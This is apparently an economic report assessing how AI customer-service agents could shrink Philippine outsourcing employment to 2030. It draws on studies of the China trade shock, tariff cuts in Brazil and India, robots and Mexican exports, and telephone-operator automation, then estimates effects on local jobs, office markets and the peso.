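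OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known prediction of rapid job loss at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. He said some categories of job would be "totally, totally gone" and named customer support as the main example. He argued that an AI could already do everything a company's support worker could, in one quick call with no transfers or mistakes. On this view, companies have no reason to keep paying for a slower and less reliable service.

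Tests did not support Altman's description of what AI could do when he made his prediction. OpenAI's own voice model completed only 30% of Sierra's phone tasks the following month. Sellers reports that in May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly and completely AI would displace jobs. But he was talking about jobs in general, and voice agents had improved a great deal by then, so his original description was more accurate than when he first gave it.

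Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that change will be slower because AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They still regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and they criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

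Outsourced customer service has fewer of these bottlenecks than medicine. A client can send 5% of its calls to an AI agent without a clinical trial, and switch back the next day. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks, and it is easy to check whether a refund went through. Someone who accepts their general argument could still expect contact centres to change faster than most workplaces. But Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank both had to reverse some of their decisions, which suggests organisations can misjudge even a fairly simple change.

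The disagreement is about how quickly clients will act once an AI agent is good enough. If Altman's original view is right, they should cut human hours within months of a rise in true resolution rates, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would expect a delay of years. They would expect the longest delays at companies with old software and strict regulators, such as banks and insurers, the Philippine industry's largest clients.

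### Three paths to 2030

The table uses the earlier formula to calculate how many workers the whole Philippine industry would need, starting from 1.9 million at the end of 2025. Claims, invoices and software requests count as contacts, and every path includes an assumed 10% rise in output per hour from AI assistance. The resolution rate is the share of all work that AI completes alone in 2030. The annual change starts from the 1.96 million workers IBPAP expects at the end of 2026.

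A worker who leaves one call centre for another counts as attrition for the employer but stays in the industry. The table therefore uses the share of workers who leave outsourcing altogether. These rates are assumptions, and they are lower on the faster paths because people are less likely to quit when fewer other jobs are available.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate in 2030 | 15% | 30% | 60% |
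| Growth in volume per year | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Increase in length of remaining contacts | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Workers leaving the industry per year | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Workers at the end of 2030 | 2.06 million | 1.69 million | 0.90 million |
| Average change per year, 2027–30 | +1.3% | –3.6% | –17.7% |
| Newcomers hired in 2027 | about 320,000 | about 165,000 | none |
| Possible through reduced hiring alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

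The resolution rate affects the number of workers more than demand does. Even if volume grew by 6% a year on the fast path instead of staying level, the industry would have only 1.2 million workers in 2030.

On the slow path, the industry keeps growing but needs slightly fewer recruits than the 340,000 or so it would have needed in 2025 at the same 15% exit rate. Clients keep renewing per-seat contracts, and AI agents remain mostly limited to simple text requests. An early sign of this path would be a headcount close to IBPAP's forecast of 1.99 million at the end of 2027.

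On the middle path, employment falls by about 270,000 jobs between 2026 and 2030 without requiring any layoffs. Firms would hire about half as many newcomers as in 2025, so people looking for their first office job would bear most of the loss. The first signs would be smaller training classes and fewer entry-level vacancies. Clients would then renew contracts for fewer seats. Headcount at the end of 2027 would be about 1.89 million, the same as two years earlier, so it might not attract much attention.

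This path fits the current evidence best. Service departments were already cutting staff by a little over 2% a year on average before they had much experience with the newest phone agents, and outsourced workers are easier to cut than employees. A 30% resolution rate is also well below what the most successful companies report, so it allows for lower rates at clients with old software and difficult contacts.

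On the fast path, firms would have to dismiss roughly 460,000 people over four years even if they hired nobody, on top of the about 600,000 who would leave the industry by choice. The path's 60% resolution rate is what Gartner's 2025 forecast implies if three quarters of contacts are common issues, and xAI already reports 70% for Starlink's support calls. The path also assumes that volume stays level because cheaper countries, onshoring and tools such as ChatGPT take all the growth in demand.

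The clearest early sign would be AI agents at large banks or telecoms companies resolving more than half of phone calls with no rise in repeat contacts. Clients would then close whole accounts instead of cutting some seats, more workers would be put on floating status, and attrition would fall because workers could no longer find other jobs. By the end of 2027 the industry would have about 1.6 million workers, after losing about 350,000 in one year.

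## What earlier trade, offshoring and automation shocks did to regions

If AI agents completed 60% of the Philippine industry's work by 2030, more than half of its jobs would go, most of them in a few cities. Economists have not yet been able to study such a collapse in office work, but they have studied many regions that lost factory jobs to imports or machines. In most of those regions, few people moved away, and jobs or pay stayed depressed for a decade or more. Economists had once expected people who lost such jobs to find others or move within a few years.

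### Measuring a region's exposure

A surge in furniture imports hurts a town with furniture factories more than a town that cans vegetables, even if both have the same number of factory workers. Economists therefore measure how badly a shock hit each industry nationwide, and weight that by the industry's share of local jobs:

E_i = Σ_j s_ij x_j

E_i is region i's exposure, s_ij is the share of its jobs that were in industry j before the shock, and x_j is the size of the shock to that industry. For imports, x_j is the growth in imports of the industry's products divided by the number of workers in the industry nationwide.

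The table shows two invented regions, each with a fifth of its jobs in manufacturing.

| | Import growth per worker in the industry | Share of jobs in region A | Share of jobs in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | $12,000 | 15% | 5% |
| Food processing | $1,000 | 5% | 15% |
| Everything else | $0 | 80% | 80% |
| Exposure per local worker | | $1,850 | $750 |

Region A's exposure is 0.15 × $12,000 + 0.05 × $1,000, or $1,850 per worker, which is $1,100 more than region B's. If more exposed regions then lose more jobs than similar but less exposed ones, economists attribute the difference to the imports.

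### The China shock in the United States

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) is the best-known study to use this measure. It compared 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market. Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, adjusted for inflation.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything. In a housing boom, for example, furniture imports and American furniture jobs may both grow, which would hide any harm from the imports. The economists therefore predicted each area's import growth from China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If sales of Chinese furniture were rising in all of them, the cause was probably in China.

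Each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced manufacturing employment by 0.60% of the working-age population, and total employment by 0.77%. From 2000 to 2007, imports per worker rose by about $1,060 more in a fairly exposed area (at the 75th percentile) than in a fairly sheltered one (at the 25th). If each area had 150,000 people of working age, the exposed area would lose about 950 more manufacturing jobs than the sheltered one, and about 1,220 more jobs in all.

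Higher unemployment accounted for about a quarter of the fall in employment, and people leaving the labour force accounted for the rest. The employment rate, the share of working-age people with a job, fell by 1.11 percentage points among people who had never been to college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of imports, but only outside manufacturing. Local shops and services had fewer customers, and former factory workers were competing for jobs there. Average factory pay may have held up only because the lowest-paid workers were the first to lose their jobs.

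Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. Wage and salary income fell by about $550 a year per working-age adult, while benefits rose by $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for 23 cents of the $58, and disability insurance for $8.40. Autor and colleagues estimate that about one in ten people who lost work went on to receive disability insurance, and most recipients stay on it until they retire or die.

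Few people seem to have left the exposed areas. The study found no clear effect on the working-age population, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

### Ten years after the surge

Chinese imports stopped gaining on American producers around 2010, but the exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). From 2000 to 2019, Chinese competition reduced the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, about 55% of the actual decline. A fall in total employment matched 86% of that loss. The harm kept growing until 2013, three years after the import surge ended, according to Brookings' 2021 summary of the paper, also titled *On the persistence of the China shock*.

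Places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. Growing industries tend to hire graduates, and a town that depends on one industry may also lose the suppliers and skills that could have attracted another employer. Autor and colleagues found some support for both explanations. They also found that employment rates in coal-mining areas were still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, although the effects were smaller than those of Chinese imports.

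### The national total

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many jobs the US as a whole lost to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. It starts with the industries that competed directly with Chinese goods, which it estimates lost 560,000 jobs to the imports. That was about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing employment, from 17.2 million to 11.4 million.

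Acemoglu and colleagues then added the effects on suppliers and customers. When a steel mill closes, for instance, iron-ore mines lose a buyer. Including these links raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs lost in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate estimate from local data, which also covered the effects of laid-off workers spending less, was 2.4 million. They found no robust evidence that other local employers expanded as workers became available, although in theory they should have.

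Even the highest estimate is only about 200,000 jobs a year, or 0.14% of a national workforce of roughly 140 million. A shock can therefore devastate particular towns while barely changing national employment figures.

### New jobs, but for other people

When a region regains jobs, they may not go to the people who lost theirs. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the estimated effect on an area whose exposure was one standard deviation above average, which is a fairly severe shock. The job figures are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the 2010 total is the sum of the two rows above it.

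| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | –0.8 | –1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | –0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | –1.4 | –1.0 |

By 2019, exposed areas had gained more jobs than other areas, yet a smaller share of their people were working. Both can be true because their working-age population had grown about 5% more. That difference falls to 3% after adjusting for how fast each age group was growing before 1990, so some of the extra growth probably reflects earlier trends.

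These later results are less certain than the loss of factory jobs. The estimated effect on the employment rate for 2019 is not statistically significant. The finding of population growth also conflicts with the 2021 paper, which adjusted for more differences between areas and found a small net outflow of people.

The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. They went largely to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first recorded job in the United States. Women accounted for about three quarters of the net increase. The pay was also worse. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid comparable workers more than the national average, compared with 39% of other workers. All of the exposed areas' extra job growth was in industries that paid comparable workers less than that average.

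People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job ten years later if they lived in an exposed area. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but those from exposed areas were more likely to be in a low-paying industry and less likely to have moved up to a well-paid job.

They were also less likely to have taken a job in another area, though economists would have expected the opposite. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons: family ties, a lack of money to move, cheaper housing in declining towns, and factory losses in many of the places where these workers might have gone.

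The long decline in manufacturing jobs came mainly from factories hiring fewer young people without degrees, and much less from existing workers leaving. In this report's middle scenario to 2030, Philippine contact centres would also shrink mainly by hiring fewer people.

### How well the estimates hold up

The regional studies compare places, so they can't show the national effect on their own. Suppose region A loses 1,000 jobs to cheap furniture, and shoppers elsewhere spend their savings in ways that create 1,000 jobs in region B. The comparison would show a gap of 2,000 jobs even though the country had lost none. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, published a critique that makes this point and argues that the research has been "widely misunderstood". The national totals have a milder version of the same problem because they also rely on comparing industries or areas,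 and would miss any gain that all of them shared.

Cheaper goods were one such gain. Economic models generally find that trade with China made the United States as a whole slightly richer. But Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, her review of the 2021 paper, notes that even with generous estimates of the savings to shoppers, more than 5% of Americans may have lived in areas that became poorer in real terms.

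One of Bertrand's objections is that the method counts imports that compete with American products but leaves out American exports to China and the cheaper parts that American factories could buy. The 2013 study had partly tested this. Subtracting exports from imports reduced the effect on manufacturing employment from 0.60 to 0.45, and excluding imported parts reduced it to 0.49. But with those parts excluded, the fall in pay outside manufacturing was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for job losses than for lower wages.

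Automation in the same industries at the same time does not seem to explain the job losses linked to Chinese imports. The 2013 study adjusted for each area's share of routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate. A larger share did predict a faster decline in manufacturing, but the adjustment hardly changed the estimated effect of imports. Areas that later faced Chinese competition had also not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, as they should have been if long-term decline were the real cause.

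The 2008–09 recession may have prolonged the damage from Chinese import competition. Areas more exposed to Chinese imports also tended to be hit harder by the recession (the correlation is 0.48). According to research that Bertrand cites, people who lose their jobs in a mass layoff lose twice as much income over the long run when unemployment is above 8% as when it is below 6%. Falling house prices also kept some owners from moving, because they could not sell for enough to repay their mortgages. The effects of a similar shock might fade sooner in a strong economy.

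The damage also varied by country. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs because parts got cheaper and exports rose. How a region fares seems to depend heavily on whether it has something else to sell.

Sending service work abroad seems to have done little harm to American workers at first. Liu and Trefler (2008), whom Autor and colleagues cite, estimated that outsourcing services to China and India between 1996 and 2006 had minimal effects on Americans' jobs and earnings. The losses were spread across the very large US economy, while the new jobs in India were concentrated in a few cities.

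### Brazil and India

Other developing countries are more comparable to the Philippines. Fewer of their workers can claim unemployment benefits, and many who lose a formal job turn to informal work, such as street selling or casual labour, with no contract or social insurance.

Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), the economists Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak used the tariff cut in each industry to measure each region's exposure. Regions with larger cuts had long declines in formal employment and earnings compared with other regions, and the effect on earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten.

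Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the growing losses in Brazil to slow changes in investment. A factory owner does not scrap good machines the day a tariff falls, but may decide not to replace them when they wear out. As factories close, the remaining ones lose nearby suppliers and customers, which makes the region less attractive to investors. Economists had expected such losses to fade. *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021), a study of South Africa, describes the usual reasoning that affected workers eventually change industry, retire or die, while the benefits of trade continue.

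*Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, by Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, uses 25 years of employment records and other data to show that many people in the worst-hit regions were out of work at first, and that most of them later found informal jobs. The shock did not change the working-age population, so there was no general exodus. An employment rate that counted informal jobs would therefore have recovered while formal jobs and the pay that came with them were still disappearing.

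Between 1991 and 1997, India cut its average tariff from more than 80% to about 30%. The economist Petia Topalova found that poverty fell more slowly in rural districts whose industries lost more protection. She estimated that the cuts left the poverty rate in a district with average exposure about two percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Across rural India, that would have cancelled about 15% of the fall in poverty during the 1990s. Poor people, who were least able to move, suffered most, and the effect was stronger in states with strict labour laws.

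Hasan, Mitra and Ural (2007) dispute this. They compared Indian states instead of districts and found that states more open to foreign competition tended to have less poverty, especially where labour laws were flexible. Comparing whole states could miss damage to particular districts, but it also captures gains in nearby cities that a comparison of rural districts would leave out. Both studies suggest that the harm was smaller where employers could easily hire and dismiss workers.

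### When exporters lose foreign customers

Exporters whose foreign buyers automated or bought elsewhere are also a useful comparison, because a call centre would lose customers abroad, whereas the Brazilian and Indian factories lost sales at home.

Mexico is the most studied case, because its factories supply American companies that have installed many robots. Marius Faber (2020) measured each Mexican region's exposure to American robots, based on the industries its people worked in. Between 1990 and 2015, employment fell in the more exposed regions relative to the rest, and their exports weakened too. Machine operators with little education lost the most. These results fit the theory that robots make it cheaper for American companies to bring production home.

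A World Bank study by Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) also found that American robots hurt Mexican exports. It estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers reduced the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Unlike Faber, however, it found no overall effect on Mexican wage employment between 2004 and 2014. Manufacturing jobs declined where they were easy to automate and increased elsewhere. The study covers a shorter period than Faber's, which might explain part of the difference.

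Robots in rich countries can increase demand for poorer countries' products. In a study of many countries, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that when rich countries had 10% more robots in an industry, they imported about 6% more from developing countries in that industry and exported about 12% more to them. For example, a carmaker that uses robots to cut its prices sells more cars and so needs more wiring from Mexico.

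The effect on a supplier therefore depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. A wiring supplier can gain work when robots assemble cars, but probably not when robots make the wiring. An AI agent that answers customers' calls is like the second case, because it does the work the supplier was hired to do.

The end of textile quotas shows how fast an export industry can shrink when its buyers are free to buy elsewhere. For decades, rich countries limited clothing imports from each producing country, so buyers had to spread their orders across many countries. The last of these quotas expired on 1 January 2005, and many orders moved to China and other low-cost producers. In the Dominican Republic, employment in the export zones' clothing factories fell from about 130,000 in 2004 to about 40,000 five years later, or about 21% a year. That is slightly faster than the fast path for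 Philippine outsourcing.

The end of the quotas was one of several causes of the job losses in clothing. The Dominican peso rose sharply just before the quotas ended, which made workers more expensive in dollars, and the 2008–09 recession cut American demand. Other exporters in the zones, including medical-device makers and call centres, added some jobs but far fewer than the clothing factories lost. These figures are headcounts, so they do not show what happened to the workers.

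### The telephone operators

The closest historical match to a call-centre agent may be the telephone operator, who connected calls by hand. In the early twentieth century, the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that automated telephone switching in different years. When a city changed over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50–80%, a loss equal to around 2% of all jobs held by young women in the group AT&T mainly hired.

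Young women who reached working age after the switches arrived were just as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants and other services, which made up for the lost operator jobs even during the Great Depression. But ten years later, women who had been operators when the switches arrived were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working at all.

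As in the areas hit by Chinese imports, newcomers adapted more easily than the people who already had the jobs. Brookings quotes the China shock economists as presuming that losing a job does the same harm whether trade or technology causes it, which is consistent with the operators' experience. But later generations may have succeeded because of conditions that other places lack. Operators held a small share of the jobs in large cities with varied economies, and offices were hiring more and more secretaries. A city where one worker in five depended on the same industry would need far more replacement jobs.

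### Comparing the shocks

The sizes in this table are not directly comparable because some studies measured jobs and others measured earnings or poverty. For duration, "at least" means the effect was still visible when the study ended.

| Shock | Size | Speed | Duration | How people and places adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, United States | 2.0–2.4 million jobs nationwide, 1999–2011 | Fastest over about ten years | At least nine years after the import surge ended, though the newest estimate for employment rates is uncertain | Fewer people in work; factories hired fewer young people; newcomers took lower-paid service jobs |
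| Decline of coal, United States | Smaller regional effects than Chinese imports | Gradual, from 1980 | More than 25 years | Fewer people in work |
| Tariff cuts, Brazil | Effect on earnings tripled between year 10 and year 20 | Cuts took about five years | At least 20 years | Joblessness, then informal work; working-age population unchanged |
| Tariff cuts, India | Rural poverty about two percentage points higher at average exposure (disputed) | Most cuts within six years | At least until the late 1990s | Poverty fell more slowly; few people moved |
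| American robots, Mexico | Weaker exports; studies disagree about job losses | Gradual, from the 1990s | Unclear | Fewer machine operators; job growth in some less automatable areas |
| End of textile quotas, Dominican Republic | About 70% of clothing jobs in export zones, partly for other reasons | Five years | Unclear for workers | Factory closures; a few new jobs in other export industries |
| Automatic telephone exchanges, United States | 50–80% of young women's operator jobs in each city | Sudden in each city, about 20 years nationwide | At least ten years for existing operators; no lasting fall in employment for later entrants | Newcomers went into office and service jobs; former operators took lower-paid work or stopped working |

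## What losing outsourcing work would do to cities and national economies

When a client ends a contract with a Philippine call centre, the workers lose their pay, local shops, the landlord and the government lose income, and the country earns fewer dollars. Losing 500,000 of these jobs would cut national employment by about 1% directly, and probably by 1.4–2.7% once local businesses cut staff too. The damage would be much worse if the jobs disappeared over three years rather than ten.

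### One lost contract

Suppose an American client ends a contract for 1,000 workers. At the average price of $20,100 per worker, the Philippines loses $20.1 million a year in exports. At the 2021 average IT-BPM salary of about 440,000 pesos, the workers lose 440 million pesos a year in pay, or $7 million at the exchange rate of October 2026. That average overstates call-centre pay but predates five years of raises. The rest of the $20.1 million had paid for managers, rent, power, software and the outsourcing firm's profit, and some of it went abroad.

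The landlord loses about 23 million pesos a year, less than 2% of the contract's value. This estimate assumes that the call centre needs three square metres per worker, because staff work in shifts and some work from home, and that it pays the market rent in Quezon City, part of Metro Manila. *Philippines Office Figures Q2* (2026), a report by the property firm CBRE, puts that rent at about 646 pesos per square metre a month.

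The government loses perhaps 44 million pesos in tax, a tenth of the workers' pay. Someone earning 440,000 pesos a year owes roughly 20,000 in income tax, and pays about 24,000 in value-added tax if they spend half their salary on taxed goods. A beginner on 20,000 pesos a month owes no income tax. Outsourcing firms pay little tax themselves, because exporters in the special economic zones get a tax holiday of several years and can then pay 5% of gross income in place of most other taxes.

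### The local multiplier

The workers' spending also kept other people in work. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs that one job supports when it sells its output outside the region. A simple version is

m = (w_o/w_l) × sk/(1 − sk)

Here w_o is pay in outsourcing, w_l is pay in local services, s is the share of pay that workers spend at local businesses, and k is the share of those businesses' revenue that goes to wages. Suppose s is 50% and k is 40%, which makes sk 0.2. The average IT-BPM worker earned about 2.6 times the Metro Manila minimum wage in 2021, so m is 2.6 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.65. The 1,000 workers therefore supported about 650 waiters, drivers, shop assistants and others. This excludes the guards, cleaners and caterers whom the outsourcing firm paid directly.

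The economist Enrico Moretti found in *Local Multipliers* (2010) that each new manufacturing job in an American city led to 1.6 jobs in local services. Moretti and Per Thulin (2013) found only 0.4 to 0.8 in Sweden. The calculations below use 0.4 and 1.6 as the low and high multipliers. Neither study covers a developing country. Swedish unemployment benefits keep people spending after they lose a job, which suggests the multiplier would be higher in the Philippines. But many Filipinos in local services work for themselves, and they would probably earn less rather than stop working.

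The Philippine industry has used a much higher number. In its 2016 roadmap, it projected 1.8 million outsourcing jobs in 2022 and 7.6 million jobs in total, or about 3.2 indirect jobs for each direct one. At that ratio, the industry's direct and indirect jobs would now make up 16% of all Philippine employment, which is hard to believe when the industry contributes about 5% of GDP. Such totals usually count everyone who sells something to the industry or its workers, including people who would find other customers without it.

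### Offices in Metro Manila, Cebu and Bengaluru

Office markets can give an early warning of job losses, because a company that expects to need fewer workers may stop leasing space before it lays anyone off. The Metro Manila figures are from the property firm Colliers, as reported in *Makati office market defies Metro Manila slump* (Magsaysay, 2026). The Cebu figures are from CBRE, as reported in two SunStar articles, *Cebu office vacancies drop to 5-year low as demand surges in 2025* and *Cebu office vacancy may hit 20% on AI, new supply* (2026). The Bengaluru figures are from JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* on the city (2026).

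| | Office vacancy | Recent change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 19.5% (third quarter of 2026) | Net take-up in the first nine months down 42% on a year earlier | Magsaysay |
| Cebu | 11% (end of 2025) | Forecast to reach 18–20% by the end of 2026 | SunStar |
| Bengaluru | 11.4% (second quarter of 2026) | Up 0.8 points in a quarter, with leasing down 24% | JLL |

Reported vacancy rates depend on which buildings a firm counts. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2026) puts Manila's rate at 13.8% in the second quarter, compared with CBRE's 19.2%. For Cebu at the end of 2025, Inquirer's *Riding on Cebu’s property boom* gives 17%, compared with CBRE's 11%.

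AI does not seem to be the main reason for Manila's empty offices. Colliers blames political instability, the conflict between the United States and Iran, inflation and borrowing costs, according to Magsaysay. In the second quarter, an outsourcing company also agreed to take 33,000 square metres in a future building, one of the biggest commitments in years. Even so, CBRE called that quarter the thinnest in five years, not counting such advance deals and developers' use of their own buildings.

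Cebu provides better evidence of an AI effect. CBRE's head of leasing in the Philippines, Jie Espinosa, said in April that a decline in demand from IT-BPM was "no longer avoidable". SunStar reports that the average office lease fell from about 1,500 square metres in 2025 to between 150 and 400 in early 2026, and that companies were taking 12 to 18 months to decide on a lease instead of three to six. The city had a record of about 30 deals that quarter, but at those sizes they totalled at most 12,000 square metres, compared with about 32,000 in an average quarter of 2025.

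New buildings could still explain most of the forecast rise in Cebu's vacancy. CBRE counted 178,000 square metres available in April and expected developers to add 110,000 during 2026. If the available space was still 11% of the total, leaving the new buildings empty would be enough to raise vacancy to nearly 17%.

Manila has already suddenly lost one industry that relied on foreign customers. In 2024 the government banned offshore gaming operators, online casinos that served mostly Chinese gamblers and rented large offices near Manila Bay. In mid-2026, 40.9% of the Bay Area's office space was still empty. CBRE's *Philippines Office Figures Q1* (2026) found that new demand had "not come close to filling the void". The same report says almost all the tenants in Alabang, a business district in the south of Metro Manila, are BPO companies. Alabang's vacancy rate is already 28.6% and still rising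 despite lower rents.

JLL attributes the fall in Bengaluru's office leasing partly to companies' uncertainty about how many people they will need as they adopt AI. Yet rents there rose 5.4% in a year. Capability centres accounted for 70% of the city's leasing in the first quarter, according to *India’s office market defies global headwinds* (JLL, 2026). They may therefore be making up for weaker demand from outsourcing firms.

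Forecasts for the whole region are more optimistic. *Apac office demand to withstand AI disruption as growth moderates* (Chong, 2026) reports projections from CBRE, which earns money from leasing offices. CBRE expects office employment in Asia and the Pacific to grow by 14% between 2025 and 2030 if AI displaces no workers, and by 2% even if companies automate routine office work aggressively. But the region includes cities such as Tokyo and Sydney, so its total office employment could grow even if Cebu's fell by a quarter.

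### Foreign exchange and the peso

Outsourcing brings the Philippines almost as much foreign currency as its workers abroad send home. The central bank expects $34.8 billion from outsourcing and $36.7 billion in cash remittances in 2026, according to *Global trade headwinds to widen Philippines BoP and current account deficits* (Chan, 2026). The industry association, IBPAP, forecasts $42 billion for outsourcing, but it counts revenue differently. Remittances go straight to households, while part of outsourcing revenue goes to foreign owners and suppliers.

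The country needs both because it spends more abroad than it earns. Its current account, which adds up trade, investment income and remittances, had a deficit of $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Daily Tribune's *Floodgate drags BOP into deficit as remittances stay strong* (2026). The central bank expects the deficit to reach $20.3 billion, or 4% of GDP, in 2026.

At $20,100 per worker, losing 500,000 jobs would cut exports by about $10 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. At the central bank's lower count, the drop would be about $9 billion. The current account would worsen by less, because outsourcing firms would send less profit abroad and import fewer computers, and unemployed workers would buy fewer imported goods. If these savings came to 40% of the lost exports, the deficit would widen by $6 billion, from 4% of GDP to about 5.2%.

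The country would then have to attract more foreign money, run down its reserves or let the peso fall. The peso was already at a record low of about 62.9 to the dollar in October 2026, and reserves had fallen to $99 billion, their lowest in three years, according to the news page of 菲律宾商报's *行業分析師：IT-BPM與企業擴張推動菲律賓辦公樓需求激增* (2026). In the spring, the central bank had expected reserves to end the year at $111 billion. The recent weakness comes more from expensive energy and investors taking money out than from outsourcing, but it leaves the country less able to absorb another loss.

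A weaker peso makes fuel and imported food more expensive for everyone. It also makes remittances worth more in pesos and Filipino workers cheaper in dollars, which could save some contracts. But cheaper labor lowers outsourcing prices only slightly. If 60% of a firm's costs are in pesos, a 10% fall in the peso lets it cut the price of a $4 contact to about $3.76. In the earlier example with a 70% resolution rate, the firm would have to charge less than $2.29 to compete with AI.

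India would have much less trouble with its currency than the Philippines would. From April to June 2026, India's services surplus of $52.2 billion covered 61% of its $85.7 billion goods deficit, according to the Reserve Bank of India. Losing 25% of BPO exports would cost India about $3.5 billion every three months, enough to double its small current account deficit for April to June. But over a year, the loss would be only about 0.3% of India's GDP, compared with 2% for a similar percentage loss in the Philippines.

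### If 500,000 Philippine jobs disappeared

The table shows the loss of 500,000 jobs, about 26% of the industry, in equal steps from the 2025 total. It assumes that 10% of workers leave outsourcing by choice each year in the three-year case and 12% in the ten-year case, when other work is easier to find. For comparison, the middle path to 2030 loses about 67,000 jobs a year.

| | Over three years | Over ten years |
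|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing jobs lost per year | 167,000 | 50,000 |
| Direct loss as a share of national employment | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Other jobs lost, low multiplier (0.4, Moretti and Thulin) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Other jobs lost, high multiplier (1.6, Moretti) | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| All jobs lost as a share of national employment | 1.4–2.7% | 1.4–2.7% |
| All jobs lost per year as a share of national employment | 0.5–0.9% | 0.14–0.27% |
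| Newcomers hired in the first year | about 20,000 | about 175,000 |
| Export income lost each year by the end | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Export income lost in total over ten years | $85 billion | $50 billion |

Over ten years, outsourcing firms could shrink by this much and still hire more than 100,000 newcomers every year. If they shrank by the same amount in three years, they would hire almost nobody, and a whole cohort of students would miss the usual way into office work. Many existing workers would also lose their jobs as clients cancelled contracts.

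If 500,000 salaries disappeared, the government would lose about 22 billion pesos a year in income tax and value-added tax, or around 0.5% of national government revenue. That loss is manageable, but the government would also collect less from local businesses while more people needed help.

Offices would take longer to recover. If 350,000 of the lost jobs were in Metro Manila, about 1.05 million square metres of office space would empty and vacancy would rise from 19% to 31%. At the pace of net take-up in the first nine months of 2026, tenants would need more than six years to fill that space, even if developers built nothing new.

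A smaller city could lose a far larger share of its jobs than the country as a whole. Suppose Metro Cebu has 1.4 million workers, of whom 200,000 are in IT-BPM, and loses the same 26% of those jobs. The direct loss would be 3.8% of local employment, and the total, including indirect losses, would be between 5% and 10%.

### How it compares with US losses to Chinese imports

The highest estimate of American job losses to Chinese imports, 2.4 million over 12 years, was about 1.7% of national employment. Job losses in the Philippine example would be about as large a share of the country's employment, at 1.4–2.7%. Over ten years, with the low multiplier, they would also happen at the same pace as the American losses, about 0.14% of employment a year. Over three years, they would happen three to six times as fast.

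Outsourcing workers have some advantages over the Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. They are younger, they have experience with computers and foreign customers, and most have some college education. The imports did less harm to Americans who had been to college. Outsourcing workers also live mostly in large cities, where it should be easier to find another job than in a town that depended on furniture factories.

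These advantages matter less if AI reduces hiring for other office jobs at the same time. When the telephone companies replaced their operators, offices were hiring more and more secretaries. A former call-centre worker today would apply to banks, insurers and retailers, which can use the same AI agents. IMF staff estimated in 2025 that about a third of Philippine jobs were highly exposed to AI and that 14% of workers were at risk of displacement. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (October 2025) found that job listings in the region had fallen by about 20% in the occupations that AI could most easily replace, relative to others. None of these figures is a forecast of what would happen if outsourcing collapsed.

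For many workers who lost outsourcing jobs, the alternative would be a job at or near the minimum wage, which is less than half the average IT-BPM salary. Informal work often pays even less. The employment rate could recover while incomes stayed low, as happened in Brazil after its tariff cuts.

The Philippine economy is also weak. AMRO (2026) expects growth of 3.4% in 2026, down from 4.4% in 2025, and inflation of 5.4%. Domestic companies are therefore unlikely to hire several hundred thousand extra people in the next year or two. India is better placed because its services sector has been adding millions of jobs a year, though few of them pay as well as outsourcing.

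### What could replace the work

IBPAP expects capability centres, healthcare, banking and financial services to provide most of the industry's growth to 2028. Philippine capability centres employ about 270,000 people. If their employment grew by 10% a year, they would add about 90,000 jobs in three years and 430,000 in ten. They could therefore replace most of the lost jobs over ten years, but not over three.

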